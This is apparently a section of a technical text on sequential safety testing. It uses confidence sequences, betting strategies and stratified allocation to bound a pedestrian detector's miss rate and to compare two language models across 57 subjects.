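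### Checking results while the test runs

If a team watches the results arrive and stops as soon as they look good enough, the guarantee from the ordinary bounds no longer holds. A detector with a 1% miss rate has a 5% chance of passing the 299-image plan. If the team can move on to the 473-image plan after one miss, the chance rises to 7.6%. If it can also move on to the plans with 628 and 773 images, the chance rises to 10.7%. If the team could go on forever, with a check for every additional miss, the detector would eventually pass by chance.

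Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, simulated comparisons of two equally good systems. Repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% interval and stopping as soon as it favoured one particular system gave a false result in 16.4% of 10,000 simulations, instead of the 2.5% expected from a single check.

A confidence sequence gives a bound after every input, and with 95% probability all of these bounds are correct at once, so the team can stop testing whenever it likes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build such sequences from a betting game. To test whether the miss rate could be 1% or more, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each image before seeing the result. The odds are fair if the rate is exactly 1% and unfavourable to the gambler if it is higher. In either case, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. If the gambler reaches 20, the team can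 rule out rates of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

One simple betting strategy suits a detector that the team expects to miss 0.1% of pedestrians. Each success multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.009, and each miss divides it by 10. At a true miss rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair.

| Misses so far | Images in the fixed plan (chosen beforehand) | Images in the betting plan |
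|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |

For a given number of misses, the betting plan needs more images than a fixed plan, but it saves images because the team does not have to choose a row in advance. If a detector's true miss rate is 0.1%, the test stops at 332 images 72% of the time and after about 445 on average, and the detector always passes eventually. The fixed plan with 628 images rejects the same detector 3% of the time.

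The advantage grows with the number of cells. For 100 disjoint cells with a true rate of 0.1% in each, the fixed plan of 1,049 images per cell takes 104,900 images and accepts the system 93% of the time. Using the betting plan in every cell takes about 44,500 images on average. An acceptance claim can still use the full 5% risk in each cell, because a bad cell has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

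The betting strategy has to suit the detector. A detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians meets the limit but may never pass, because in a typical run of 200 images the 199 successes multiply the money by about 6 and the one miss divides it by 10. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore adjust the size of each bet to the results so far, which is valid as long as the gambler fixes the bet before seeing the next result. The team also needs a rule for when to stop testing a bad detector.

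Each new input must fail with probability equal to the cell's failure rate, regardless of what the team has already seen. Successive frames from one drive break this condition, and so does retraining the detector halfway through. TestifAI's early stopping has no error guarantee. It processes inputs in batches of 100 and stops once successive estimates agree within half a percentage point. For a detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians, most batches contain no misses, so this rule would usually stop after a few hundred images, whether the allowed miss rate was 1% or 0.01%.

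### Pooled and separate sequences

Hait compared how many questions it takes to show which of two language models has the higher average score, using either one overall claim or separate claims for each stratum. The comparison used the models' stored answers to questions in 57 school and university subjects. The pooled design drew each question from the intended mix of subjects and used one confidence sequence for the overall difference. The stratified design used a separate sequence for each subject and stopped when the weighted sum of all 57 showed which model had the higher average. The pooled design needed a median of 305 questions, and the stratified design needed 30,385.

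The ratio is about 100 because the stratified design, like Wright's sum, allows for bad luck in every subject at once. Hait calls this design intentionally conservative and notes that sharper methods exist when only the overall result matters. The experiment also measures a difference between average scores rather than a failure rate, so the ratio does not carry over to a pedestrian detector. Separate bounds for a detector still need more images than one overall bound, 16 times as many in the case of 16 equally common cells.

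A team that cares about a few mixes of conditions can choose a design between the two. Hait defined three mixes of the 57 subjects and drew one stream of questions for all three. Showing that the same model was better under every mix took a median of 285 questions, compared with 185 to 205 for a single mix under the same one-sided rule. A car maker could similarly test one detector for the traffic of three countries if it fixes the three mixes before testing.

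### Moving tests between cells

In *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019) use the test results to estimate the failure rates that Neyman allocation requires. After each result, their algorithm sends the next input to the cell where it should most reduce the variance of the overall estimate. The algorithm adds a margin to each cell's observed variance, and the margin shrinks as the cell gets more inputs. A daylight cell with no misses in its first 100 images therefore still receives some. Yu and colleagues prove that the variance of the final estimate exceeds the best possible one by at most an amount of order k log n/n<sup>2</sup>, for k cells and n inputs in total. The variance itself shrinks only as 1/n, so in a large test the variance added by not knowing the failure rates in advance is negligible.

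This result concerns the precision of an estimate. The usual bounds assume that the number of inputs in a cell does not depend on the test results, so a team that uses test results to decide how many inputs each cell gets needs confidence sequences for a safety claim.

The best allocation then changes too. The width of a typical confidence sequence shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, so the team minimises the sum of w<sub>c</sub>σ<sub>c</sub>/√n<sub>c</sub>, where σ<sub>c</sub> is the standard deviation of the results in cell c. The sum is smallest when one more input would reduce it equally in every cell, which makes n<sub>c</sub> proportional to (w<sub>c</sub>σ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>2/3</sup>. This spreads the inputs more evenly than Neyman's rule. In Hait's stratified design, an adaptive version of this rule lowered the median number of questions from 32,485 under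 equal allocation to 30,385 when all subjects had equal weight. When subjects counted in proportion to their number of questions, it lowered the median from 33,085 to 23,985. These savings of 6% and 28% are much smaller than the hundredfold difference between 57 separate sequences and a single pooled one.
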